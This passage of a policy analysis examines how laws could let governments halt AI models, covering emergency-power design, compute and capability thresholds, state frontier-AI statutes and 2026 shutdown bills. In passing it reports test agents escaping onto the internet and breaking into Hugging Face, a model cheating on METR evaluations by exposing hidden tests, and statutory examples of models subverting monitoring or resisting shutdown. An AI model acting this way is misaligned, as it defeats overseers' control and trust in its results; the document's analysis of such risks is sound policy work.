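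Critics object to both kinds of growth. The R Street Institute complained in *President Biden’s Defense Production Act power grab* that minerals for electric-car batteries have almost nothing to do with defence. In *The Defense Production Act*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the definition "ever-expanding".

But the Act's strongest powers shrank. The original Act required annual renewal, and Congress was already limiting its powers during the Korean War, according to Bell, a historian whose study the US Army War College hosts. In 1953, Congress let the powers to requisition property and to control wages and prices expire. Presidents today can use the Act for many more purposes than Truman could, but with fewer powers. Not every expansion followed a crisis either. The 1994 change came when Congress was reorganising civil defence after the Cold War.

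### What a missed catastrophe costs democracy

A high threshold would reduce misuse, but it would also prevent some justified orders. Vermeule argues in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that people who design constitutions to guard against abuse often neglect the countervailing risks. A catastrophe can damage democracy as well as kill people. Congress and President Bush enacted the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. An AI disaster could lead to equally hasty laws.

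We can compare the two dangers by extending the earlier arithmetic for mistaken halts. Let *H* be the harm from halting a safe model, *L* the harm from a catastrophe that a halt would prevent, and *R* the lasting harm to democracy each time officials use the power, rightly or wrongly. Halting the model is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above (*H* + *R*)/(*H* + *L*).

If *H* is 1, *L* is 9 and there is no ratchet, the threshold is 10 per cent. A ratchet cost of 1 unit doubles it to 20 per cent, so the ratchet is a reason for a more demanding trigger. But if panicked laws passed after a catastrophe would do a further 5 units of harm to democracy, *L* rises to 14 and the threshold falls to about 13 per cent. If those laws would do more than 10 units of harm, the threshold falls below the original 10 per cent.

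All these figures are invented, but the result is a problem for anyone who relies on Higgs to defend high thresholds. On his theory, large crises make government grow, so an early order that prevented one could leave government smaller than the crisis would have. But officials cannot know which early orders will prevent a large crisis. If most are false alarms, they will repeatedly leave government larger while giving the country little protection.

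Posner and Vermeule (2004) also argue that emergencies can make good reforms politically possible. Little, a journalist writing for History.com, reports that Congress passed the National Emergencies Act after a Senate committee found in 1973 that four old emergencies were still in effect, including one that President Truman had declared during the Korean War. Anger over Watergate and the bombing of Cambodia drove that reform more than any new threat did, so it shows that scandals can lead to limits on government, which differs slightly from Posner and Vermeule's claim.

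### Moving from one statute to another

If one law's trigger is hard to meet, officials may also turn to another law with an easier one. This would defeat the purpose of the high threshold and could leave the affected company with fewer protections.

Tariffs are the clearest recent example of officials switching from one statute to another. On 20 February 2026, hours after the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, the White House announced a 10 per cent tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The UnPopulist's *Trump Has Other Means to Make Tariff Mischief* reports that officials had begun preparing alternatives after the hearing in November.

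After the Court closed off the broader law, officials turned to section 122, which is narrower and not obviously easier to satisfy. It requires a serious international payments problem, caps tariffs at 15 per cent and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. However, the change did remove one check. *Messy tariffs send Capitol Hill scrambling* (Everett, 2026) explains that Democrats could force regular votes against the IEEPA tariffs and pass a rebuke with a simple majority, but could not do so under section 122. According to *Congress Voted to Expand Presidential Tariff Power* (DeLuca, 2026), Congress itself then widened the president's tariff powers in September through a bill on Russian sanctions.

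The events involving Anthropic are more ambiguous. Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos under a law with a looser trigger than IEEPA's, as the substitution theory would predict, but there is no public evidence that officials considered IEEPA and rejected it as too demanding. Export controls are the Commerce Department's ordinary work, and an "is informed" letter was the quickest tool it had.

The Pentagon, however, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, whose trigger is easy to meet, but then chose a supply-chain risk designation, which required stricter written findings. Officials may have preferred to exclude Anthropic, or they may have worried that the Act could not force it to supply a different product. An easily met trigger is of little use if the statute does not clearly authorise the order officials want.

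Congress could try to prevent substitution by making a new AI law the only authority for halting a model. It did something similar for domestic wiretapping in 1978. President Bush nevertheless authorised some wiretaps without court orders after September 2001, and his lawyers argued that a later Act on the use of military force allowed them. An exclusivity clause would still help a developer in court, because under *Youngstown* a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

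### Rising majorities for each renewal

A legislature could make emergency orders increasingly hard to extend, rather than making the first one hard to issue. The American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed such a "supermajoritarian escalator" in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), with terrorist attacks in mind. The president could act alone for a week or two. An ordinary majority in Congress could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 per cent, the following two 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent.

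Suppose the government halted a model on 1 March 2027 and Congress applied Ackerman's percentages to the order. In the table, the president can act alone for one week, the order can run for two months after each vote, and every member votes.

| Deadline for the vote | Share needed | House votes | Senate votes | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Majority | 218 of 435 | 51 of 100 | 8 May |
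| 8 May | 60 per cent | 261 | 60 | 8 July |
| 8 July | 70 per cent | 305 | 70 | 8 September |
| 8 September, then every two months | 80 per cent | 348 | 80 | Two months later |

From September, 21 senators could end the order. Today, opponents need 67 senators and 290 House members to end a national emergency over a president's veto. Ackerman's scheme therefore shifts the burden from an emergency's opponents to its supporters. After two months, a company that the president's party disliked would usually be safe if the opposition party defended it, but a company that both parties disliked would get little help.

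The first vote would be the weakest safeguard. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most emergency declarations under a bill that required its approval, although there might be fewer declarations or they might be shorter (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under Ackerman's timetable it would have faced one vote, with no supermajority required.

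A persistent danger creates the opposite problem, because just over a fifth of the Senate could end a halt that was still necessary after six months. Ackerman would answer that six months is long enough for Congress to pass an ordinary law. That seems reasonable for the trend case, in which the concern about AI research could last for years.

Officials might also evade the schedule by letting an order expire and issuing a new one. *Our Amicus Brief in the Section 122 Tariff Case* (2026), published in Reason by opponents of the tariffs, argues that on the government's reading, a president could declare a new payments problem whenever the 150 days ran out. An AI law would have to treat a second order as a renewal if it was based on the same facts.

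### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. It can apply to a single order or to the whole statute, and its effectiveness depends on who must approve the renewal. Many national emergencies have lasted for over a decade because presidents can renew them alone.

Reformers therefore want Congress to approve each renewal. In testimony that the Brennan Center published in 2024, Goitein proposed that a new emergency end after 30 days unless Congress approves it. The Cato Institute suggests 20 days, and 90 days for emergencies under IEEPA. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress in November to begin enacting limits. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) says these limits include short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer judicial review.

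The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* recommends that statutes passed during a crisis expire after four to five years. That would make Congress reconsider a hastily written AI law, but it would not protect a company that the government targeted in the first year. It could also remove a useful power at a bad moment if Congress were deadlocked when the law expired.

### Compensation and review after the event

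Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 requires the government to pay reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers a loss because of emergency measures. The government must also open an inquiry within 60 days of the emergency ending, and Parliament must receive the report within 360 days. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau used the Act for nine days in February 2022 against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa with lorries. The judge who led the inquiry concluded, with some reluctance, that the legal threshold had been met, but a Federal Court judge ruled in 2024 that it had not.

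Their disagreement shows why an inquiry should not replace a court. But both proceedings made the government defend its evidence in public, and officials who expect to do so may prepare a better case before they act. An inquiry that could obtain internal messages would be especially useful to a company in political disfavour, since the messages between Pentagon officials and Anthropic helped Judge Lin find that the official reason was a pretext. An inquiry would be much less useful if the government could choose the investigator or classify the findings.

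Compensation would reduce the damage to a developer that had done nothing wrong. Its effect on officials is less certain, because they would be spending public money, and an administration determined to punish a company might accept the expense. If the government had to pay for every halt, it might also hesitate to stop a dangerous model, and developers would have less reason to avoid building one. A law could limit payment to cases where a court or inquiry found that the trigger had not been met. Customers such as Legion LegalTech would receive nothing unless the law also covered them.

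### When the first order cannot be undone

All these designs assume that someone can reverse the first order. Congress can vote to lift a halt, but it cannot restore weights that the government made a developer delete. Compensation also cannot undo the disclosure of trade secrets that officials passed on to a competitor. Even a temporary halt could do permanent damage if a small developer ran out of money or its researchers left.

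A legislature could address part of this by limiting what the first order may do. Officials acting on credible evidence could pause a training run or suspend access to a model, provided the developer kept a secure copy. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and a judge's prior approval, to destroy the weights or take over the company, because later votes and payments cannot put those actions right.

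This division works less well if the effects of waiting are also irreversible. No government can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. An official who expected publication within hours would have a strong case for ordering a delay on weaker evidence, because the developer could still publish the weights later if the official was wrong.

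## Numerical triggers and discretionary standards

A law that lets officials pause a model on credible evidence still has to specify what the evidence must show. The legislature could set a bright-line numerical trigger, such as an amount of training compute or a count of deaths, or a discretionary standard, such as "serious and immediate danger", that officials would apply case by case. Several AI laws already use numerical thresholds to determine which companies must report on their work, but a threshold for stopping that work would need to be much more reliable.

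### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Harvard law professor Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court or an official decides afterwards what counts as a violation. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers must determine the right number in advance, but less work to apply.

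Rules suit situations that come up often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and 1 unit each time it is applied, while a standard takes 10 to write and 10 to apply. The totals are equal after 10 uses. After 50 uses, the rule has taken 150 units and the standard 510. After three, the totals are 103 and 40.

In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) also counts the costs to private parties. A developer bears these costs whenever it asks its lawyers whether a planned model is covered. That question comes up before every large training run and is much the same each time, so a rule suits it well. Halting a model is rare, and the three test cases have little in common. A threshold based on the number of servers an AI agent broke into would have caught the July incident but missed both GPT-6 Astra and the research at Anthropic. On cost alone,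 Kaplow's analysis favours a standard for halt orders.

His analysis is less decisive in an emergency. Under a standard, officials leave the hard thinking until the first case, when they may have only hours to do it and a mistake may be irreversible. Warnings could also become common even if halts remain rare. If officials had to assess a dozen alarming test results a year, a rule for sorting them would soon save more work than it took to write.

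### A number as a filter

Training compute is the most common numerical trigger in AI laws. Heim (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calls it an imperfect proxy for risk but recommends it as an initial filter to identify models for closer examination, because officials can measure it early and outsiders can check it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, because it is less directly related to risk than a model's capabilities are.

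The EU's AI Act uses compute in this limited way. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk category. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must substantiate the argument. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument must rest on what the model can do.

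Crossing the threshold does not by itself justify a recall. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the same category as models above it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### The figures in three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that this threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order. A developer counts as "large" and has more duties if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

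The laws also set numerical thresholds for harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition sets no numerical threshold for how likely the harm must be, so someone has to judge whether the risk is "foreseeable and material."

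| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Bars a large developer from operating without a filed disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes |
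| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

None of these laws lets an official halt a model because it has crossed a threshold. The closest provision, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, says a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact details. The stated penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly identical provisions.

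If a developer refused to file the statement, New York's attorney general might go further and ask a court to stop the developer under a separate state law against persistent illegality in business. But the developer could end the case by filing the statement and paying what it owed, no matter how dangerous its model was.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have banned deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. That trigger combined numerical thresholds for the harm with a discretionary standard for the risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March. That version repealed the earlier text and contains no such ban.

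All three laws also penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so a company's promise to pause at a certain capability level has some legal force. But in California the penalty for breaking it is at most $1 million, and a company can rewrite the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### When the reporting clock starts

SB 53 requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A developer that expects deaths because of a model's capabilities, but has had no qualifying incident, does not have to make this report.

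Deciding whether the break-in at Hugging Face meets the definition would require judgement, because the figures of 50 people and $1 billion would not settle it. The break-in did not kill or injure anyone, so it could qualify only under the part that covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. That part excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" and requires a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a hacking test and that the risk had not risen much. A regulator could reply that the test was not supposed to include escaping onto the internet.

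OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, so if the incident did qualify, the company had until 4 August to report it in California. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have produced an earlier warning.

The state laws may help more in the trend case because they also cover models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could then learn of a company's concerns about automated research before the company released anything, but they would need another law to act on those concerns.

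### Why training compute makes a poor trigger for a halt

Training compute has a great advantage as a trigger because a developer knows the figure before the model exists. The AI Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*) notes that training takes considerable planning, so developers allocate compute in advance. A government could therefore stop a run before it produced anything dangerous.

Training compute is a weak guide to what a finished model will do, so a fixed compute trigger can, over time, halt more harmless models while missing more dangerous ones. Suppose better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with a third of the compute each year. A model that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 4 × 10²⁵ next year, so it would fall below the American threshold without becoming any safer. As companies buy more chips, ordinary models also cross compute thresholds.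 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months.

Training compute also leaves out the computing used to run a model after training. Many models can solve harder problems when given more time, and an operator can run many copies at once. The state laws count the original training run and later modifications, such as fine-tuning, but not this use. The EU also counts computing used to make synthetic training data, according to another recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The state definitions do not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have different totals under EU and California law.

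### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

A time horizon measures ability more directly than compute does. A law could, for example, let the government halt any model with a 50 per cent time horizon above 24 hours. But when METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, in June 2026, it got three very different estimates.

METR's estimate for Sol depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

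| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the longest tasks take people about a day, so a 24-hour trigger would be at the limit of what the tests can measure.

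A legislature could write METR's standard method into the law, but that method counts cheating as failure, which lowers a model's score. The more often a model broke the rules, the less likely it would be to trigger a halt. Counting cheating as success could exaggerate what a model can do in ordinary work, where there may be no hidden answers to find. The better choice depends on the danger the law addresses. For a law about cyberattacks, a model's skill at extracting hidden code is part of what officials need to know.

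The law would also have to specify how to treat uncertainty, which is again a choice between strict and loose standards of evidence. Both of METR's confidence intervals for Sol include the 24-hour threshold. Neither method would trigger a halt if the whole interval had to be above the threshold, but both would if only the upper end had to be.

METR based its view of Sol on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, not on the three figures. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement seems more useful than any of the three figures, but it depends on METR's discretion. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

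### Measures that a developer can influence

The share of research led by AI would be an even weaker trigger. Anthropic used its own models to arrive at its figure of 26 per cent, and if the law set the line at 25, a small rating error would decide whether the company had to stop. Anthropic could also lower the figure without changing its research, for instance by having a person approve more steps so that fewer tasks counted as led by AI. A legal threshold would give it more reason to do this.

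Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. That is welcome if the threshold tracks the danger, but less so if a developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and recover the lost ability by running the model for longer. The state laws count affiliates' revenues, so a developer cannot avoid the $500 million revenue threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. But a laboratory with billions in investment and no products could train a very powerful model without becoming a "large" developer. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but would not need a safety framework.

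Governments can change a threshold that no longer works, though this also takes time. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself and must do so when technical progress makes it necessary. As of 27 July 2026, the text of the EU AI Act still had the original threshold of 10²⁵.

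### The faults of discretion

Officials who can wait for better evidence sometimes wait too long, as the EPA did with aldrin and dieldrin. Officials with discretion can also act very quickly, as they did with the order against Fable 5, but no developer could have predicted that order by reading the regulations. A company that does not know what will trigger a halt cannot easily make its next model safe enough to avoid one.

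The most serious fault is favouritism, of the kind that Judge Lin's findings about the Pentagon bring to mind. A numerical threshold that applies to every developer would make favouritism easier to expose, though companies and governments could still lobby over where to set it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. One advantage is that this lobbying takes place before anyone knows which model will next cause alarm.

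### Combining a number with judgement

A legislature can use a numerical threshold without letting it alone decide the outcome. Crossing the threshold could require officials to review the model, which would reduce delay because they could no longer ignore it. It could shift the burden of proof to the developer, as the EU presumption does for coverage and American pesticide law does for safety. Or the law could allow a halt only if a model crosses the threshold and officials also find it dangerous. These designs differ in how they handle a model that the threshold misclassifies.

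| What crossing the line does | A safe model above the line | A dangerous model below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Halts the model automatically | Stops | Keeps running |
| Forces a review | Keeps running unless the review goes wrong | Keeps running unless officials can also start a review without the number |
| Shifts the burden of proof | Keeps running if the developer can show that it is safe | Stops only if the government proves the danger |
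| Permits a halt if officials also find danger | Keeps running unless officials misjudge it | Keeps running, whatever officials find |

Requiring both conditions best protects companies from a government that wants to punish them, but it also prevents officials from acting on a danger that nobody thought to measure. If the number is wrong, a forced review does less harm than any other intervention, so lawmakers could set its threshold low and accept many false alarms. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a review triggered by any of METR's three estimates would have led officials to the other test results that METR found reassuring.

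Shifting the burden of proof matters more when the measurement is poor. METR's doubts about its own figures would probably defeat the government if it had to prove that Sol's horizon was above 24 hours, or OpenAI if it had to prove that the horizon was below that. A legislature could avoid this by making the developer prove something within its control. OpenAI may not be able to establish how long a task Sol can complete, but it can show how often its safeguards failed under attack and let officials repeat the tests.

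## Shutdown powers proposed in 2026

In 2024, a year before it passed SB 53, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 to make sure developers could stop a dangerous model themselves. Before training any model that needed more than $100 million of computing, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down fully. Several of the largest developers strongly opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 he asked state agencies how California could require such a "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

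By then members of Congress had introduced two bills that would let the federal government order a shutdown itself. Neither had become law as of early December. Either bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to write rules requiring the largest AI companies to keep the technical means to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut it down.

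The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. That phrase could mean the particular system, in which case a new model would be exempt in its first year, and GPT-6 Astra would have been exempt for all of 2026. It could also mean all the company's systems above the $100 million threshold, in which case OpenAI is probably covered already. The department could resolve the ambiguity, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

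The department could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", meaning that one of four things has happened outside red-teaming or other structured testing:

- A system has interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system has done something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
- A system has hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
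- A "loss-of-control scenario" has occurred.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples are a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions, subverts monitoring, or gains access to its own weights without permission. The list is not exhaustive, and the definition does not require harm. Read literally, it covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test from a customer's software so that the program appears to work. But an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the department would struggle to defend a complete shutdown in that case.

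The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, decides whether an incident has occurred. The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill sets no standard of evidence for that decision and no expiry date for the order. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, which makes the order easier to reverse, and must warn users how the order may affect them. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

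A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. The order stays in force throughout. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill does not address whether the order stays in force during the court case, so the company would have to persuade the judges to suspend it under their ordinary rules. Unlike the export-control law, the bill does not exempt these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the court could presumably examine the department's evidence.

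The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu as their caucus chair, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before January.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. The bill would require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Section 8 would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. This power would cover training and unreleased models, which most existing laws do not.

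The secretary could act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent. A final order needs a written finding, expires after 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new one. The government could restrict a model for 135 days before it had to make a second written finding. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it.

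The secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. The summary does not give the standard of proof. If the hearing followed the formal procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act, the standard under *Steadman* would be a preponderance of the evidence. The developer could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

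The trigger depends on two definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk almost as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The word "present" describes the risk, so on a literal reading the harm could be years away. This reading is close to the meaning of "imminent" that the Supreme Court adopted in *Meghrig*.

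A developer would have a good argument for a narrower reading. Elsewhere, the bill requires independent evaluators to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which implies that a model may carry some. If any present catastrophic risk also justified an emergency order, the secretary could halt a model that the evaluators had just approved. A court might avoid that result by requiring the harm to be near.

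On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version. The revision would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, whereas the July bill would stop them from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast found that no new bill text had followed, so the July bill is still the only version with legal wording.

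### California's recommendations

California's Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with advice from four outside experts, and Governor Newsom's office released it on 18 November. The report's main proposals include state safety standards, continuous outside testing, an emergency shutdown power and a power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

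A California proposal would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of escaping human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would apply while the developer challenged it in court, unless a judge suspended it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order.

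Press accounts differ on whether officials would need "credible" or "compelling" evidence, and the governor's summary gives no standard. UA.News, which relied on the Turkish agency Anadolu, uses "compelling". The choice would matter a great deal in a statute. One well-sourced report of a dangerous flaw might count as credible evidence, but a court would probably read "compelling", which has no settled legal meaning in this setting, as closer to clear and convincing evidence. A legislature could avoid the dispute by using a standard that courts already know.

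The state would step in only if a developer did not contain a system that had gone wrong. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the power would apply when the developer refused to do so, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that it would also apply when the developer was unable to. Companies would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, and outside testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to stop.

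These recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts on them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with them from January.

The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) describes an earlier Californian proposal, ballot initiative 25-0034, which would have created a seven-member AI Safety Commission. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could have issued emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delayed a company's plan to expand an AI system's capabilities. Supporters had 180 days from 4 February to collect signatures, and the measure does not appear to have reached the ballot.

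### The SAFE AI Act outline and a review before release

On 19 November, House members Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The outline is not yet a bill, and it contains little else about the emergency power. "Immediate" sounds stricter than "imminent", and a developer would use the word to argue that a danger two years away does not qualify.

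Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, which would let the government intervene in some cases without an emergency. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency 30 days to test a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Officials would not have to show any danger to start the review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

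The table compares the four proposals for emergency powers. "Not stated" means the bill or the published account of the proposal does not address the point.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) | California's report | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of loss of human control | A "serious and immediate danger" |
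| Standard of evidence | Not stated | A written finding for a final order; the secretary must justify it, but the strength of proof is not stated | "Credible" or "compelling" evidence; accounts differ | Not stated |
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of commerce | State officials; which agency is not stated | Not stated |
| Permitted measure | Any proportionate action, including shutdown | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat, up to shutdown | Stopping the model |
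| Duration | Not stated | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding | Until the imminent danger passes | Not stated |
| Review | Reconsideration by the secretary; D.C. Circuit | Expedited hearing; district court; D.C. Circuit | Court challenge, with the order in force unless a judge suspends it | Not stated |

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those totals are 31 and 11 votes short of what they would need to override a veto by President Trump, who has rejected new AI rules. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees some room for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

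### What the two federal bills could do in the three test cases

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill might not cover that incident. The bill exempts tests, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The drafters probably did not have the incident in mind when they wrote the exemption, because the bill's text carries a drafting date of 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything.

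The government could answer both points. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents had left their controlled environment. OpenAI would rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The release problem looks easier to overcome. The law covers a company that offers at least one qualifying system to others, but whether a system qualifies depends only on its computing cost. OpenAI's public models could therefore bring the company under the law, and its research model would count if it had cost enough to develop.

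A shutdown order would still have come too late, because OpenAI was already ending the test runs when it disclosed its role. The bill's reporting rule might have helped more. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If that was a covered incident and the company had recognised it as one, Homeland Security would have received a report by mid-June, about a month before the break-in.

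The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers internal use, so the commerce secretary could have acted against the unreleased model, but only after finding a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The break-in was weak evidence of a risk on that scale. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that its strongest powers apply only at the catastrophic level. OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control, but it might have kept running the model.

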